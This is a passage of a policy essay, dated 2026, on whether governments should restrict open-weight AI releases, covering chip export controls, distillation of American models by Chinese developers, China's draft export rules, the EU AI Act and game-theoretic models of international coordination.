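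China is also trying to replace the foreign equipment. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's new immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, are not yet ready for production. It adds that American and allied companies are speeding up China's effort by continuing to service equipment there. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces how the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict the sale of chipmaking machines. As Chinese-made chips improve, the fraction f in the formula rises and the delay shrinks.

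### Learning from American models

A developer short of chips can reduce the compute it needs through distillation, which uses a stronger model's answers as training data. The formula doesn't account for distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because these models also benefit from someone else's compute.

In 2026 American officials made increasingly specific accusations that Chinese companies were copying American models. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A day later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while avoiding detection. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts both statements. On 8 September three American security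 agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Fedasiuk agrees that it is standard, since every AI laboratory uses it, often on its own models. Fedasiuk thinks Washington should punish large-scale fraud used to obtain a model's answers, but leave distillation itself alone.

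It is harder to say how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but not how many months it saves.

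The second view has stronger support. Fedasiuk points out that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came mainly from a change in how the company used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents was also its own. Fedasiuk expects that ending the covert extraction would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

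Even partial dependence on American technology weakens the objection, which assumes that foreign models will arrive whatever the United States does. If Moonshot's next model will be better because Moonshot can query Anthropic's models, its release date depends partly on who can use those models and on what terms. The probability q, that people would get the capability from another source anyway, is then partly under American control.

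Control of model access is weak in practice. A company can close suspicious accounts, check who its customers are and limit bulk use. But anyone with legitimate access to a model's answers can turn them into training data, which is why Fedasiuk considers a ban on distillation unenforceable. Barring all foreigners is a very crude measure. Under the June 2026 directive, Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone. A company that restricts access also loses customers, while any benefit goes mostly to others.

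Once someone publishes a model's weights, controls on access cannot take back what the model has learned or prevent other developers from copying it. A developer can run the model on its own machines and collect as many answers as it likes to train a new one, without using an account that someone could close. This applies to a published Chinese model that learned from an American one, and even more directly to an American model that its maker published.

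### Running the weights

Anyone can download published weights, but not everyone has the machines to run them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. The model reportedly has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes when each is stored at four bits, or half a byte. They fit on a portable drive, but to run at full speed the model has to be held in the chips' memory. At 80 gigabytes per chip, holding the weights alone takes 18 chips, and processing a user's text requires additional memory.

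Few people own 18 such chips, but many companies rent them out. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, renting all 18 costs $54 an hour. That would deter someone who is merely curious, but not a criminal group that expects to earn more than the rental cost from an attack. The working attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each in computing.

The hardware barrier also falls with time, so large models can't be counted on to stay hard to run. If the compute needed for Kimi K3's abilities drops sixfold a year, and developers split the saving evenly between a smaller model and less training data, then after two years a model with about 470 billion weights would have the same abilities and fit on three chips. The even split is a guess, and developers may prefer to spend the saving on a more capable model of the same size.

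As long as open-weight models are hard to run, cloud companies are a possible point of control. A company that hosts an open-weight model can police its customers much as the developer of a closed model does. Truth on the Market proposes that policymakers focus on the firms that provide access to models instead of on export controls. Rules for these firms could reach the many users who never download a model. A cloud company that only rents out chips knows much less about what its customers run on them.

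A government could require these companies to check their customers, but the November rule covers only significant volumes of computing for companies based in China. It would not apply to a criminal elsewhere who rents 18 chips for a weekend. A customer refused by an American cloud provider might also turn to a Chinese one. According to Sharma, Chinese companies give away weights to sell the services around them, so they have a strong reason to accept such customers. But their capacity is limited if the House committee is right that China depends on foreign clouds.

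Repositories are a weaker point of control. Hugging Face could remove a model, or altered copies of it without the safeguards, but this would mainly hinder casual users, who are unlikely to do much harm. Anyone who had already downloaded the files could post them elsewhere, and Alibaba runs its own large repository, ModelScope. Meta's LLaMA spread without an official host after it leaked in 2023.

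Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects bans on open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The US could enforce such a requirement on a foreign developer mainly through the developer's American customers and hosts. This could make the version used by companies safer, but it would not change copies on private machines.

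### Does this leverage support a release restriction?

Controls on chips and model access slow foreign developers whether or not domestic developers may publish their models' weights. Someone could therefore favour these controls and oppose any limit on American releases.

An open release by an American company can erase the lead that these controls create. If the controls keep Chinese developers a year behind and an American company then publishes its best weights, everyone has the model, including the Chinese developers. Pilz and colleagues note more generally that a leader who releases a model lets others get past the compute barrier. A country that accepts lost sales and diplomatic friction to control chips therefore has a reason to restrict its own most capable releases as well.

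The controls in turn make a release restriction more valuable. In the earlier example, a restriction broke even with a delay of two months. Halving the foreign developer's compute would add 4.6 months to that delay by the formula, producing a net gain of about 28 units before subtracting the drawbacks of the chip controls.

As the Ergo case showed, though, a release restriction causes no delay when the best open-weight models are already Chinese. Even then, controls on chips and model access could slow the next Chinese release.

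American export policy has never combined chip controls with limits on open-weight releases. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled some weights, but Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on compute, explained on Lawfare's podcast that it left out public weights and covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The government never enforced the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026. By Kaplan's figures, its threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released that year. The same threshold could miss equally capable open-weight models, so a restriction on releasing them would have to rely on tests of what a model can do.

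## Would other governments adopt matching restrictions?

Other governments also have hospitals and power grids to protect, and what they allow may depend on what their rivals allow. The objection assumes that their policies would stay the same if one government restricted releases. If every country able to build the most capable models restricted their publication, premise 2 would fail without anyone having to slow foreign developers down.

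### When restraint pays

Suppose two countries can each produce a dangerous open-weight model. If only one publishes, it gains influence worth I and the other loses the same amount. If both publish, these effects cancel out. Once either publishes, each country suffers harm H, counted after subtracting whatever good the model does there. A second release adds nothing to H, because one public copy is enough. With invented numbers, the results (A's first, then B's) are:

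| Choices | Influence outweighs harm (I = 3, H = 2) | Harm outweighs influence (I = 3, H = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A restricts, B publishes | −5, 1 | −8, −2 |
| A publishes, B restricts | 1, −5 | −2, −8 |
| Both publish | −2, −2 | −5, −5 |

When influence outweighs harm, each country does better by publishing, whatever the other does. Both therefore publish and end up at −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither published. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by breaking a promise of restraint, so an agreement would need penalties, or a concession worth more than the 1 unit a country gets by publishing alone.

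When harm outweighs influence, a country still does best to publish if its rival publishes. But it now does best to restrict if its rival restricts, since publishing alone brings −2 instead of 0. This is a stag hunt, in which the main obstacle to mutual restraint is mistrust. A country should restrict if it thinks its rival's chance of restricting is above I/H, which is 60 percent with these numbers.

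The most useful evidence on whether governments would match each other's restrictions comes from the country with the strongest open-weight models, which in 2026 was China. Nobody else has published anything equal, so for now its rivals are in effect restraining themselves. If its government knowingly allows the release of a stronger model, it probably judges that the influence gained outweighs the harm, and if it blocks the release on security grounds, it probably judges the opposite. Decisions by a country that is only catching up reveal less, because most of the harm has already happened.

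### What China gains and what it fears

Beijing has good reasons to let its companies release open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, says the country has gone "all in" on open-source AI. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites prestige abroad and the chance to undercut American laboratories' revenue as reasons. Limits would also weaken China's pitch to lower-income countries that its models are a cheap tool for development, as Semafor noted in July.

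A shortage of chips strengthens China's case for open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve their users while training new models. If a start-up gives away the weights, other people run the model on their own machines. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, likewise treat Chinese support for open weights as a response to a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders say leaves the country about two years behind. American chip controls may therefore slow Chinese model development while giving China more reason to publish its models.

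Webster doubts the common view among outsiders that the Communist Party will turn against open weights for fear that dissidents will use them. Identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many Chinese citizens unnoticed, and developers build some political discipline into the weights. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change the Party's position, though they evidently had not done so by August. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in the South China Morning Post (Shen 2026), similarly says that as open models approach the risks of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release.

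The value of H in the table rises as models get better at dangerous tasks, but the value of I does not necessarily rise. So a government could favour publication for years and then oppose publishing the next model.

### From July's talks to October's draft

Chinese officials were considering limits by the summer. On 7 July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The talks covered both open and closed models, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026), and officials discussed treating the theft or leaking of such technology as a national security offence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the options went as far as barring public release.

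Accounts of the talks often mention three tiers: registration for basic models, a security review for frontier models, and a ban on exporting the most sensitive models. There was less evidence for the tiers than for the meetings. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found no published regulation, only reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. By mid-August, however, Cheung and Wang judged that Beijing was converging on such a tiered system.

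Both sides can find support in Xi Jinping's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" and also to "ensure security and controllability". Some observers took the first phrase as a decision to keep publishing model weights. Webster disagrees, noting that the wording on open source goes back to a 2017 plan that predates today's language models, and that Chinese law routinely pairs development with security. Webster thinks the government wanted both openness and security and had not decided how to balance them.

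The ministry then proposed, on 16 October, adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a licence to export a restricted one. The ministry explained how this would apply to open models in answers to reporters, published as CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Open-sourcing an AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, so a company could publish almost as soon as it filed. The rules would not cover technology that is already public, or access through apps and hosted services. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would normally need a licence.

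In an October commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS took the draft as a sign of a possible change of course. The published terms restrict open releases only slightly. Cheung and Wang had expected frontier models to face a security review before release, but the draft offers open releases an automatic licence instead. This gives the government advance notice and a procedure it could later tighten by making the licence harder to get.

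Exporters of the listed technologies had to register from the day of the announcement. Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered and then published models and licensed them abroad, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?") by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with state television. MiniMax's registration also covers some models it has yet to release, according to Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). Neither report mentions a refusal.

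The tests in the draft correspond only partly to danger. Yuyuan Tantian gives examples of the numerical thresholds: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion weights, or abilities among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the second. The strictest rule for models would ban the export of any model trained on what China classes as core national data, whatever its size and even if it were harmless to everyone else.

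One provision of the draft could matter much more, because it would prohibit the export of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict AI-assisted discovery of security flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses this alongside Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the model used in the Firefox attacks. The ban would barely affect open-weight models if it covers only dedicated malware tools, but it could stop the most capable releases if officials apply it to general models that can write malware. An automatic licence would not help then, because it does not cover prohibited technology.

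So far China has acted as if the influence it gains from open-weight models outweighs the harm they might do. It leads in open weights and has let releases continue, though it could stop them. Webster infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. That inference covers only those models, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models at exploiting software flaws.

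### Why Chinese companies hold things back

A Chinese company may keep weights private because the state requires it, because it expects to earn more that way, or because it worries about misuse. Only a state requirement would bind its competitors too.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. A commercial motive is more likely than state pressure, even though the company had attended the ministry's meetings, because it had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, long before those meetings. Other Chinese laboratories had begun keeping models closed by April. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites the newsletter ChinaTalk's conclusion that they could not afford to train expensive models and then give them away.

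Moonshot published its model's weights but tried to make them less dangerous. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the draft rules, and released the weights on 4 November. The Next Web reported that removing cyberattack material from the training data cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor scored 33 percent, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement. People with the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in.

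Both decisions are evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers will publish whatever they can build. But neither is a good substitute for a rule, because Alibaba could publish Qwen4-Max next month if the market changed, and a less careful rival could release a model with the material Moonshot took out.

### What governments have discussed with each other

Diplomats have barely discussed the subject. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, Hedlin (2026) observed in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what to do about open-weight models had received "surprisingly little attention". The two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

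The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

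None of the reported commitments mentions publishing weights. The incident channel could still help indirectly, because if both governments learned through it that criminals had used an open-weight model to attack a hospital or a bank, they might raise their estimates of H together. The Compact's drafters could also require the independent checks to happen before release. These are possible starting points for a rule on weights, but nobody has proposed one.

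### How European rules reach foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act binds foreign companies without their governments' agreement. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market in the course of business, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. Companies that don't comply risk losing their European customers.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, such as writing technical documentation for regulators and appointing a representative in the EU. The exemptions don't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever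 is higher, and the European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model from the market.

The compute threshold can miss strong models. DeepSeek's report on V3, its main model of late 2024, says the model uses 37 billion weights to process each piece of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per piece), training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its abilities, but only case by case.

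Nothing in the EU's AI Act forbids publishing weights, and withdrawing a model from the market does not delete copies people have already downloaded. A developer with no European business has little to fear from a fine. Another can exclude Europeans through its licence, as Meta did when it withheld rights to Llama 4 from people and companies based in the EU, but a licence term does not prevent them from downloading the model. The Act also does little about altered copies. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

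European, Chinese and American officials would also have to agree on what a matching restriction covers. The EU starts from training compute, China's draft adds the origin of the data, and the American testing framework leaves out open models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing how openly a model is released on a rigorous assessment of its risks. That would give governments the same thing to measure, though they could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

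### One holdout is enough

Even near-universal agreement could fail, because a model published in one country can be downloaded anywhere. Suppose five jurisdictions can build a dangerous model and each complies with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If each complies with probability 0.8, the chance falls to about 0.33.

Doubt about one country also weakens the others' reasons to comply. If each of the five seems 90 percent likely to comply, any one of them would put the chance that the other four all comply at 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. That is just above the 60 percent at which restraint becomes the better choice in the table's stag hunt. If each seems only 85 percent likely to comply, the chance falls to 52 percent, and restraint is no longer the better choice.

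Defenders of coordination answer that few countries have enough compute to train such models. If only the United States and China do, only those two governments need to comply, and if each has a 0.9 chance of complying, the chance that both do is 0.81. Governments are also unlikely to decide independently. A joint American and Chinese rule would put pressure on other countries to comply, whereas they would see little point in complying if China refused.

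A country that refuses to join also publishes later if it has less compute. The formula for chip controls puts a country with a tenth of the leader's compute about fifteen months behind, so an agreement between the two leading countries could produce a long delay even if a third refused to join. But as training gets cheaper, more countries come within reach of a given capability, and each would have to join the agreement before it caught up. Agreement between today's leaders is therefore most useful for capabilities that defenders can prepare for in a year or two.

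Breaches of matching restrictions would be easy to notice because published weights are public. That makes a limit on publication easier to monitor than a limit on training. But once a breach was discovered, the files could not be recovered, and a government that wanted to cheat could leak weights anonymously and claim they were stolen. Governments would therefore have to deter releases by threatening retaliation.

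### Should one country go first?

A country that restricts its own releases first may reassure others. In the stag hunt, an American law would raise China's estimate of the probability that the United States will restrain itself, perhaps above the 60 percent China needs to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best models closed, but they do so for their own reasons and could stop, so a law would be more reassuring.

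The case against a unilateral American restriction is that China could take the market, as the backfire argument predicts, and offer nothing in return. If influence outweighs harm for China, the restriction would not change its best choice. The United States would get a payoff of −5 instead of −2 and would have given up a concession it might have traded.

This asset is probably not worth much, though. Chinese open-weight models are already ahead, so a promise not to publish weaker American ones would slightly help Chinese companies. Chips would be a more valuable offer. In the table's prisoner's dilemma, export licences worth more than 1 unit to China would make mutual restraint its better choice. But the chips would also speed up the development of the models that the agreement is meant to contain.

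Britain seems inclined to wait for others. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. As a middle course, a country could restrict only models found dangerous in testing, and let the restriction lapse after a year unless other leading countries adopt something similar. If none did, the country would have lost some users, a few of them permanently, but it could still publish the weights it had withheld. A country that publishes first and hopes to negotiate later cannot withdraw the models it has already released.
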